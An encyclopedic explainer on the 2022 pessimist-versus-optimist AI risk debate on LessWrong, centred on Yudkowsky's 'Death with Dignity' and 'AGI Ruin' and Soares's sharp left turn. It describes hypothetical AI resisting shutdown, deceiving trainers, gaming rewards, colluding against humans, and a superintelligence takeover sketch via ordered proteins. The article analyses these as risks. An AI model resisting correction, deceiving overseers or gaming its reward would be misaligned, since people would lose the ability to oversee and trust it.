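# The 2022 pessimistic turn on LessWrong and the optimist reply

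## LessWrong, MIRI and the AI risk debate before April 2022

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning whose members have argued for well over a decade about whether advanced artificial intelligence will kill everyone. In April 2022 its founder, the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, told readers that humanity would almost certainly not survive, and in June he published a long list of reasons. Over the next two years several writers from the forum, including Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, answered that the risk was a few percent or less. In this dispute, a "pessimist" thinks disaster is very likely on the present course, and an "optimist" knows the pessimists' arguments but still puts the risk at a few percent or less. Many researchers fall in between.

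By the end of 2021, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded to work on AI risk, had publicly expressed much of the pessimism in the two 2022 posts. This section explains how the forum works and what its members had already seen, to help readers judge what the posts changed.

### The forum and its votes

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began in 2006. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky moved to a new community blog in 2009 and seeded it with daily essays, known as the Sequences, on how to think more accurately. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took it over and relaunched it, with full-time developers for the first time.

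The people who write on LessWrong are mostly young and technical. Among the 558 who answered the forum's 2023 survey, the median age was 29 and more than half worked in computing, though the sample was small and self-selected. The AI discussion involves fewer people than its influence might suggest. In the two years from the end of November 2021, 454 authors wrote the roughly 900 posts under the site's AI risk and alignment tags.

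Specialists have a second venue, the Alignment Forum. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) explained that every post there also appears on LessWrong and that members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Under the rules in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, from earlier that year, only members could comment on the Alignment Forum, but anyone could comment on the LessWrong copy. The two sites share a codebase and a database, according to the *Welcome and FAQ*. In practice, professional researchers and interested amateurs have been reading the same arguments.

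Each post and comment has a score, called karma. Readers vote an item up if they want to see more of its kind and down if they want less, and the score affects how prominently the site displays it. Votes from users with more karma count for more. According to site documentation by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong vote", cast by holding the button down, starts at one point, reaches nine for a user with 10,000 karma and peaks at sixteen for one with 500,000. A strong vote from a user with 10,000 karma can therefore outweigh ordinary votes from eight newcomers, and an item's score gives little indication of how many people voted.

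Karma also combines several reactions, since a reader may upvote a comment because it is true, well argued or worth a reply. The LessWrong team tested other voting schemes on individual threads, including *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and on 24 June 2022 it added a second vote, for agreement or disagreement, to all new comment threads. This vote does not affect the author's karma or the comment's position, so a good argument that most readers reject can have high karma and a negative agreement score. Some users doubted that people would keep the two votes separate, and one pointed out that reliable agreement still correlates with approval nearly everywhere.

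The new vote applies only to comments. Posts have only karma, and both of Yudkowsky's 2022 posts went up before the site-wide change. A high score on either is evidence that influential readers wanted others to see it, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with it.

### The terms of the argument

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The term applies to present-day chatbots as well as hypothetical future machines, but Yudkowsky worries about the future machines, particularly any that could outplan their makers.

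*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. People who agree on this definition still disagree about whether a given system meets it and how long it would take to get from AGI to something far more capable.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, though definitions vary. It is easy to confuse with a forecast of when AGI will arrive. For example, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, but someone could accept that timing and still think AGI will probably go well.

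Developers train almost all modern AI by *gradient descent*. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures how wrong the network's output is with a "loss" L, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss fastest, makes the change, and repeats. This is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, and η for the size of the step. Developers choose the data and the loss, but they don't write the rules that the finished network follows, so they have to find out afterward what training produced.

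In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used it to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. The mistake was in the score, and anyone watching could see it. Pessimists and optimists disagree on the harder question of whether training on a good score would produce a system that wants what the score measures, and whether anyone could tell if it did not.

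### How MIRI came to its gloom

MIRI spent most of its effort on a different route to AI. For years it had worked on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of what a reasoning, goal-directed system is. In 2017 it began further projects alongside that work, as the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* announced. Soares later described the part that excited him most as an attempt to find workable foundations for an AI that people *could* align, without using gradient descent. The hope was for a system whose thinking would be transparent by design, unlike that of a neural network, which has to be reverse-engineered.

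In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results from its research programme. A year later it stopped making the programme its main focus. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, dated 21 December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution by MIRI, a very hard domain, or a mistaken underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because Soares thought the field faced a deadline and the project was moving too slowly to meet it.

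In the same statement, MIRI's leaders said they remained doubtful about most alignment proposals from other groups, even after losing faith in their own. Their doubt about other groups' work seems to be more important for what came later.

An outsider should probably infer less from the failure than MIRI did. Most of the work was "nondisclosed-by-default", so other researchers could not check which of Soares's three explanations was right, and only the second (that the domain is very hard) has much bearing on humanity's chances. The failure was also partial. Some staff kept trying to rescue the 2017 projects, and MIRI went on publishing theoretical work that it was pleased with, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling agents. LessWrong users could read the "largely failed" passage in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, the version posted on their site.

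### "Incredibly grim"

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held a chat with invited guests, who were anonymous by default. When asked early on what he would have researchers work on if he could direct them, he first said he did not know. He then said that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. The transcript, which MIRI published that November, contains most of the position that became famous the following spring.

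Yudkowsky argued roughly that once one group can build AGI, others will be able to within about three months to two years, through independent work or stolen code. He expected some of them to be careless or not to believe in the danger. The first group would therefore have to use its own AGI to stop the rest, but he thought an AGI powerful enough for that would be too hard to align in the time available. Asked whether the problem was technical or social, he said technical. He thought even much better coordination among laboratories would only postpone the catastrophe.

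That left what he called a "miracle", meaning that his picture of the world turned out to be wrong in some way that favoured humanity. He thought that "trying to die with more dignity" would also put people in a better position if a miracle came. He wanted AI companies to let researchers keep results secret and still earn promotion, and trustworthy people to be able to run sizeable machine-learning experiments in private. He doubted that stirring up public fear would help, since governments might respond by racing to build the technology themselves.

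One guest objected that public opposition had slowed human genetic modification by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that this opposition had been crude and uncontrolled, and had blocked good uses along with bad ones. In a preface to the transcript, he relayed a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky accepted the point, and added that he thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

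### The argument with Ngo

The chat was a prelude to a longer series, the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", which MIRI released with very little editing. The first exchange, from 5 to 12 September, was with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who thought the problem was hard but was much less sure that it was hopeless.

Yudkowsky's case relied on the idea of a "pivotal act", something done with an AGI that prevents any later AGI from destroying the world. His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. (He said he did not actually plan this, and used it to show how much power was required.) According to MIRI's summary, he held that any such act needs a system that searches through possible courses of events and picks those that score highest, a property he called "consequentialism". Soares, who moderated, compared such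 a system to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. It has to correct for whatever knocks it off course, including a human reaching for the off switch.

Ngo proposed instead that AI do the alignment research. He argued that a system trained mainly to predict or to answer questions might come to understand the world far better than people do without acquiring the machinery for pursuing goals in it. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but did not seem to have goals. Humans want power, he argued, largely because evolution trained them on tasks like taking over the tribe, and a theorem-prover would not be trained on such tasks.

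Yudkowsky replied by analogy that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. He thought research and strategic planning shared more than Ngo realised. He conceded that a program might prove one very hard theorem by combining many shallow patterns, without ever thinking in the dangerous way, but said alignment research would require the system to reason about AI code and human psychology. He saw GPT-3 as mostly a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models bigger would not by itself produce AGI.

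The two men agreed that some useful thinking was safe and some was not. They disagreed about how powerful safe thinking could become, and whether it would be powerful enough to help. Neither had much evidence. Both relied mainly on GPT-3, which they interpreted differently. Yudkowsky's confidence also rested on a deep theory of intelligence that he admitted he had repeatedly failed to convey. The theory could still be true, but readers who didn't grasp it had little reason to be as certain as he was.

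### The argument with Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about "takeoff", the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to overwhelming power. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and the two then debated it live. MIRI (2021) posted the log on 22 November.

Christiano defended a soft takeoff. He thought the essential technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, and that developers would scale it up with more computing power over the coming decades, with gradual and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky, who defended a hard takeoff, argued that nobody could forecast the path to AGI because nobody yet knew how to build it. He thought that when someone found a way, the result would probably come as a surprise and very quickly gain abilities that could save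 or destroy the world.

This matters for doom because gradual progress lets researchers see weaker versions of the dangerous behaviour, try remedies, and draw on the money and attention that visibly powerful AI attracts. If progress is sudden, their methods have to work the first time anyone needs them. Someone who expects a soft takeoff has much less reason to be certain of failure, though one doesn't guarantee safety and Christiano did not say it did. The pair continued the debate in September and again from 19 October to 27 November, when they compared predictions about near-term AI and argued over how human intelligence evolved.

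The final log, MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, came out on 2 March 2022. In it, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discussed why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour. This claim became central to the later dispute.

The extent of Yudkowsky's pessimism was therefore public on LessWrong and three other sites several months before April 2022, in most of the same vocabulary. Capable people disagreed with him at length on the same pages. But the logs were long and raw, and newcomers had to work out his position from them. He had not yet written it up as a statement for the whole forum.

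### Timeline, November 2021 to February 2024

- **November 2021:** MIRI publishes the September chat and begins releasing the conversations with Ngo, Christiano and others.
- **2 March 2022:** MIRI posts the last of the conversation logs.
- **April 2022:** Yudkowsky posts "Death with Dignity".
- **June 2022:** Yudkowsky posts "AGI Ruin", and Christiano replies with a list of agreements and disagreements. On 24 June LessWrong introduces agreement voting on all new comment threads.
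- **September 2022:** Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory, an account of how training might form an AI's values.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** Yudkowsky takes his case to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. The interview spreads widely enough that a *Full Transcript* goes up for people who prefer to read.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4. Pope publishes a detailed set of objections to the Bankless interview.
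- **November 2023:** Belrose and Pope publish "AI is easy to control".
- **February 2024:** Belrose and Pope publish an attack on "counting arguments", which infer that a trained AI will probably scheme against its makers from the number of possible goals that would lead it to do so.

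## The pessimists' case in "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky presented his position to the forum on 1 April 2022 in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The post contains little argument that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky treated that as settled and wrote mostly about how people who believe it should behave. He gave his reasons two months later in "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points that well over a hundred later posts and comments link to.

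### What the April post claimed

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that MIRI had failed but at least knew it. He gave Christiano's complicated proposals no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to produce at best a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what they could do about it, but nobody would know how to build a system without the problem. The managers would carry on because the evidence was uncertain and competitors were close behind. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic did stop, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

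He wrote that with prospects that bad, doubling the chance of survival takes it from 0% to 0%. He meant a number that rounds to zero, since doubling an actual zero would leave it at zero. He gave no estimate of his own and no calculation for one.

### Dignity, measured in bits

People find it hard to work for a goal they expect to miss. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, a short explanation by another forum user, lists three responses: change your psychology, change your beliefs (hope), or change your goal. Yudkowsky chose to change the goal from ensuring humanity's survival to improving its odds, and he called each improvement "dignity".

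He defined the unit exactly. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Dignity is the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit, and gaining one bit doubles the odds. Going from 1% to 2% moves the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of log₂(99/49), or about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% gains log₂(51/49), or about 0.06 bits. Each improvement is one percentage point, but on Yudkowsky's scale the step up from 1% counts nearly eighteen times as much. Turned around, the same arithmetic shows how much survival one bit buys from different starting points:

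| Chance before | Chance after gaining one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Because bits add up, seven projects worth one bit each would raise a 1% chance of survival to about 56%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough dignity would mean not dying at all, but told readers not to count on it. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, more bad news to arrive, and everyone to die.

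The log-odds scale changes how worthwhile the work feels when the probability of survival is tiny. It doesn't change which of two projects is better, because log-odds rise whenever the probability rises. Yudkowsky still seems to have used ordinary probability to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked more like 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off. The table shows why using ordinary probability for this is reasonable, since gaining one bit raises the chance of survival by about seventeen percentage points at 50% and by one point at 1%.

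Some readers accepted the arithmetic in "Death with Dignity" but disliked its mood. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found the phrase "death with dignity" depressing and doubted that it would help him raise the log-odds of survival. (In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand.) In the top comment, a reader called the attitude tantamount to giving up. But another reader said the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment, since he could no longer assume that experts had it in hand. The post's advice about motivation probably suits some people and harms others, and these reactions are not evidence about whether its forecast is right.

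### Against wishful schemes and desperate acts

In much of the post, Yudkowsky warns about what people might do once they believed it. He objected to the reasoning that if a plan's critics are right then everyone dies anyway, so one may as well assume the plan works. People rarely stop at one such assumption, he argued. Five independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, have about a 0.03% chance of all being true, so a plan that depends on all five is of little use. He thought that the "miracle" he had mentioned in 2021 would come from a direction nobody had chosen, and that people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation would be best placed to use it.

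He also distrusted first impressions of a plan's chances. He wrote that in an untested field full of things that can go wrong, a plan that looks certain to work might have a 50% chance, and one that looks 40% likely to work has no chance. He offered these figures as rules of thumb, without data, and someone who applied them consistently would find almost no plan worth trying.

The other temptation is to lie, or do something worse, because the stakes are so high. Yudkowsky argued against this partly because people would need to coordinate quickly if hope did appear, and they could not do so with allies who had deceived them. He also thought that extreme unethical acts would not save the world. Someone who justifies robbing a bank to help the poor, for example, overlooks the effects on banking, trust and the robber's own cause. Yudkowsky thought that people who consider only direct and obvious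 consequences should stop calculating and rely on ordinary moral intuition.

A commenter objected that someone who cares about survival should break moral rules for even a tiny improvement in the odds. The reply was that people guess so poorly about such improvements that they often mistake harm for help. That seems right for most people most of the time, but it is a claim about human judgement that would apply equally if survival were likely. Yudkowsky's line that his ethics are not for sale "at the price point of failure" depends much more on the situation being hopeless. Someone who shared his view of the stakes but thought one drastic act might work would need a different reason to refrain. Yudkowsky called himself only "relatively" safe to be near, and said he had failed to teach some of his self-described fans whatever it was he knew.

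### Whether it was a joke

Near the end of "Death with Dignity", an imaginary questioner notes the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, then tells the questioner to decide by working out what is true. A few lines later, he says that people who find comfort in the more hopeful experts will be happier and less disruptive if they keep believing them. He calls this leaving readers "an easy line of retreat".

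Many readers could not tell how much of "Death with Dignity" to believe. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, replied in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the reply about April Fool's Day were jokes, and that the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, with figures like "0%" meant loosely. He added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to adopt the "dignity" frame or any particular p(doom).

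Bensinger confirmed that MIRI's most influential leaders thought success very unlikely, but he denied that the whole research team did. In a survey he had run a year earlier, five MIRI researchers answered a question about the risk, giving 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers cannot represent an organization, as he noted, but three of them leave roughly a one-in-three chance of a good outcome, far from "0% to 0%". He also pointed out that the *Financial Times* had reported similar pessimism from Soares in 2014, when Soares gave a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares had become more hopeful for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, then less so again.

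One correspondent replied to Bensinger that the confusion was unsurprising, since the post contained jokes about which parts were jokes. He wanted to know why the leaders had become gloomier, which the April post had not explained.

### The claims of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on 5 June 2022. He introduced it as a poorly organized list of rants, which he was posting because he had failed several times to write an orderly version.

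Yudkowsky took two ideas for granted. *Orthogonality* means that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so being intelligent does not make it kind. *Instrumental convergence* means that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Even a machine that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee otherwise. Together, these ideas imply that a very capable system with bad goals would be dangerous even if those goals had nothing to do with harming people, though neither idea shows that an AI will have bad goals.

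Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that could perform a world-saving task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The difficulty, in his view, was finding the simple, robust methods without that textbook, in limited time and with no second attempt.

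The points can be arranged into roughly one argument. People must get alignment right the first time they run a dangerously capable system. Building only weaker systems does not remove the danger, because somebody else will build the dangerous one. People can train a system only in safe conditions, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions it never met in training. Training on a goal does not reliably produce a system that has the goal, and a capable system with a different goal may hide it. Researchers cannot yet read the system's thoughts well enough to find out, and the field is not on course to fix any of these problems in time.

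### One attempt, against a deadline

Yudkowsky's central point is that engineers, who usually learn from failure, cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone. He argues that researchers can experiment freely on weaker systems, but at some stage they will run one capable of overpowering humanity, and its alignment must already work. If such a system is built, the need to get alignment right beforehand follows almost by definition. The premises that need support are that people will build one and that they will do so while their methods are still immature.

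Yudkowsky supported the premise with examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, so he saw no reason to expect AI to stop near human level. He then described how a hostile superintelligence might win. It emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The result is a tiny factory that builds self-replicating machines, which kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound on what such a system could do, and cited detailed analysis of nanotechnology without reproducing it. He noted that critics used to object that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, but that this was before AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold removes that objection but doesn't establish the later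 stages of the scenario, which Yudkowsky asserted. His argument needs some route to overwhelming power, but readers who doubt this one may still accept another.

The deadline came from competition, as it had in the September 2021 chat. Yudkowsky now wrote that five other developers would catch up with the leader in two years, a number he did not derive. He thought restraint would only delay the deadline unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He wrote that the problem would be a terrible challenge by historical standards with a time limit and unlimited safe retries, or with unlimited time and a single attempt. He thought humanity had both a time limit and only one attempt.

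### Why a weaker system would not help

Yudkowsky argued that it would not be enough for a cautious laboratory to build only modest systems that could not hurt anyone. A sponge is also very safe, he wrote, but building one does not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. He thought somebody had to stop the other developers with a "pivotal act" of the kind he had discussed with Ngo. His stock example was now burning all the GPUs.

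In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky claimed that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI and that a passively safe system could perform. He argued that people cannot stop other developers without AI, because those developers are about as capable as they are. They would need a system that can think of things they could not, and such a system would be too capable to be passively safe.

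The argument works against a single decisive act by one laboratory. It is much less convincing against many limited systems that help with security, monitoring, alignment research or diplomacy over several years, none of which would be decisive alone. Yudkowsky supported his claim that such systems could not add up to enough by pointing to his community's failure to name an example, and he added that there is no reason one should exist. That failure is weak evidence, and the added point shifts the burden of proof.

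Readers also found the idea politically awkward. When a forum user wrote a *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a commenter urged the user to delete the section on pivotal acts before any executive or general saw the summary. The user kept the section because it was a key part of the argument, but removed the mention of burning GPUs.

### From safe training to dangerous use

This is one of the best-argued steps on the list. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the situations that occur in training. Developers cannot include situations in which the AI really could overpower them, because a misaligned AI that failed the test would kill them. They must therefore train on safe situations and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Machine-learning researchers call this change in situations a *distribution shift*, and it is a common cause of failure in ordinary systems.

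Yudkowsky added that the shift has to be large, because nobody can run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology for an AI to learn from. A system that can do something that big needs abilities that extend far beyond its training, and its alignment must extend equally far.

Yudkowsky also expected new alignment problems to appear as AI became more capable. Knowing nothing else, one might guess that an AI becomes able to fake good behaviour about midway through the sequence of problems. About half of them would then first appear in systems that can already hide them. Researchers could try to bring out the later problems early, in weaker systems, to study them. This would require them to predict all the dangerous problems, produce each in a realistic form, and find remedies that still hold in a much smarter system. Yudkowsky thought doing all three sounded "possibly kinda hard".

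He labelled the "middle" as a guess. He was much more definite that remedies developed in toy settings would break "with near-certainty" inside a superintelligence. The distribution shift is a good reason to worry about that, but it doesn't by itself make failure nearly certain. Some learned properties do carry over to new conditions, and the pessimists need a reason to expect that alignment won't.

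### The evolution analogy

Their reason begins with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured only *inclusive genetic fitness*, which measures how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Natural selection corresponds to gradient descent, fitness to the loss, and humans to the trained AI.

Natural selection produced creatures who like sweet food, sex and their own children, all of which raised fitness in the conditions where humans evolved, but who do not think about fitness and try to maximize it. When people came to understand the concept, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception. By Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour stayed broadly in line with fitness for about 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise, past the introduction of farming, until a quick burst of technology and self-reflection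 broke the connection in many ways at once. An AI might likewise look aligned through most of its development and fail soon after it became powerful.

The analogy to evolution is strong as a counterexample but much weaker as a forecast. Anyone who assumes that training hard on a target must produce a mind that wants the target has to explain why evolution, the only optimization process known to have produced general intelligence, did not do so. But one case cannot show how often such failures happen, and AI training differs from evolution in many ways. Developers choose the training data, can test the system as it develops, and can change course. Yudkowsky foresaw such objections and suggested that people would be rationalizing, which does not answer them. A commenter on a later post by Soares observed that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI training and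 evolution, so the human example cannot show which methods will fail. In 2023 Pope criticized the comparison at much greater length.

Yudkowsky also gave a more general reason, which may matter more than the analogy. If an AI has a false belief about how bridges stay up, its predictions fail, the loss rises, and gradient descent corrects the error. In his phrase, reality "hits back." But if the AI has a goal that recommends the intended behaviour in every training situation and something else outside them, the loss is the same as it would be with the right goal, so training doesn't correct it.

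This part of the argument is sound. If two goals produce identical behaviour in training, they get the same score. But the argument does not settle which goal gradient descent is more likely to reach, and that depends on facts about neural networks that the list does not discuss. Yudkowsky asserted that there is a simple core of good reasoning for training to find, and that alignment has no comparably simple core. From this he concluded that capabilities generalize further than alignment "once capabilities start to generalize far". Much of his confidence depends on this claim, and he gave little evidence for it beyond the human case.

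### Rewards, raters and the off switch

Yudkowsky argues that even a system that wanted exactly what its training rewarded would be unsafe. Human raters give high scores to what looks good to them, so a system could also get high scores by deceiving or replacing them. Raters also make systematic mistakes. A system that learned to predict their scores perfectly would learn the mistakes, and one that maximized the scores would seek out the cases where people judge badly. The CoastRunners boat was an early, harmless version of this problem, and its designers could see what had gone wrong, but the designers of a far more capable system might not be able to.

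One possible defence is *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. Yudkowsky argued that it conflicts with almost any other goal, because an AI that is switched off can't achieve its goals. MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it. Yudkowsky compared training corrigibility into a capable reasoner to teaching a system ordinary arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought the exception might hold in training but would probably fail on new problems.

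The conflict is real for an AI that pursues one fixed goal as effectively as it can. MIRI's failure to find a formula is weaker evidence, because researchers have built many useful properties into neural networks without one. "AGI Ruin" does not show that corrigibility must be different.

### Deception and the limits of inspection

An AI may behave well in training because it expects good behaviour to serve other goals. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Yudkowsky argued that once a system understands its situation, developers cannot learn its goals by watching its behaviour, or even tell whether it has that understanding.

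Under Bayes' rule, observing good behaviour multiplies the odds that a system is deceptive by the probability that a deceptive system would behave well, divided by the probability that an honest one would. If both are certain to behave well, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, so someone who began at 10% or 95% stays there. The possibility of perfect deception therefore removes a source of reassurance, but any reason to begin with a high probability has to come from the argument about goals.

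If behaviour is uninformative, the remaining option is to look inside the system, which is the purpose of *interpretability* research. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what was going on in the giant matrices. Researchers could graph where a network directs its attention, but they could not tell from those graphs whether it was planning to kill anyone. He also doubted that better tools would be enough. Researchers who discovered that a medium-strength system had murderous plans would not thereby know how to build a stronger one without them, and competitors would overtake a laboratory that stopped on that evidence.

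Yudkowsky's most careful point here is about using a detector in training. If developers train a network until a tool stops flagging unaligned thoughts, the network may have fewer such thoughts, or it may have ones that the tool does not recognize. Training rewards both changes. The argument doesn't show how much of each would result, but it gives a good reason to keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking.

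He wrote less about using several AIs to check one another. He argued that sufficiently capable systems could reason about each other's code and make a deal that excluded humanity. This might be true of superintelligences, but he did not claim that the systems people would first use as checkers could do it.

### The state of the field

The final points concern people, and they are the least well argued. Yudkowsky wrote that nearly everyone in AI safety chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish, and that the field could not recognize real progress. He expected a billion dollars in funding to produce mostly noise, and he thought geniuses from other subjects would not know where the difficulties lay. No organization had a plan that held up when he examined it. After twenty-one years he was still the one writing the list, with failing health and no successor, and he took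 this as a sign of a doomed world.

One of these points has some weight. In most fields young optimists attempt something hard, fail, and become cautious veterans who warn the next group. If the first serious failure kills everyone, there will be no veterans, so people should adopt their caution in advance. But the rest depends on Yudkowsky's judgement of other people's work. He said that the skill behind this judgement was opaque even to him and that he did not know how to teach it, so readers without the skill cannot check his conclusions. He also conceded that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". Two weeks later Christiano published a reply that accepted many of the dangers but rejected much of Yudkowsky's confidence.

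### The sharp left turn

That summer, Soares devoted a post, *A central AI alignment problem*, to the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He predicted that at some point an AI would begin to work well far outside its training, mastering physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, and that "in the same stroke" its alignment would prove shallow. He called this moment the "sharp left turn".

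He illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows goals given in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system's abilities generalize, and the lessons about thinking accurately carry over, but the lessons about accepting shutdown do not.

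Soares explained the difference by picturing good reasoning as a well that many kinds of training push a system into. Different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think because the same logic underlies them all, just as the same arithmetic applies to apples and pebbles. But systems that reason well can still have different goals, and no comparable force pulls those goals toward what people want. As a system reasons better, it can also see more clearly that being switched off would frustrate its goals, so improving its reasoning undermines its alignment.

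He said he was summarizing his view, not arguing for it. The commenter who had asked about differences from evolution also challenged this explanation. The commenter pointed out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, yet learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not enable people to manufacture matter in bulk, because making even a little matter takes so much energy. Scientific reasoning and the determined pursuit of goals might likewise share a deep structure but emerge at very different times. If AIs became superb scientists well before they coherently pursued their own goals, people could use them to work on alignment in the meantime, as Ngo had proposed in 2021.

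Testing the prediction before it comes true is also hard. Soares expected AI systems to score better and better on alignment measures before the turn, so he did not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence either way. He admitted that this was inconvenient, and that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn might also change it, but he could not specify the thresholds in advance, which leaves outsiders with little to check. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the argument, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Its writer traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and ends up mostly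 pessimistic.

Soares despaired because almost nobody was working on the hard part of alignment, though many readers assumed he had a different reason. He thought alignment was a normal scientific problem, perhaps somewhat harder than physics in some ways and easier in others, and within humanity's abilities. In a follow-up, he explained why he thought a range of current research proposals neglected the hard part. Someone who agreed with him about the difficulty would have reason to become more hopeful if many people began to work on the hard part.

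### A shorter statement

In April 2023 Bensinger published ten basic reasons for expecting disaster, because he thought "AGI Ruin" was long and gave too little space to fundamentals. He located the danger in plans and avoided murky questions about whether an AI is an "agent". He argued that most plans that would succeed at a superhuman feat, such as running a complete copy of a human brain on a computer, would include acquiring resources and removing threats, since those steps help with almost anything difficult. In his view, carrying out a successful plan chosen at random would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody had designed it to do harm.

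He then claimed that current machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly chosen plans more than they resemble very able humans. Training on human writing did not reassure him, because something can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud. This is the weakest step in the shorter case, because developers choose plans through training, on data and scores that favour some kinds of behaviour over others. The argument depends on how strongly training shapes the result. Bensinger's comparison helps readers see what the pessimists fear, but it does not answer that question.

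His remaining reasons include the opacity of neural networks and the poor record of complex software, which usually fails in ways its makers did not expect. He thought AGI could well be five or fifteen years away, but probably not fifty. He called the situation extremely dire but not hopeless.

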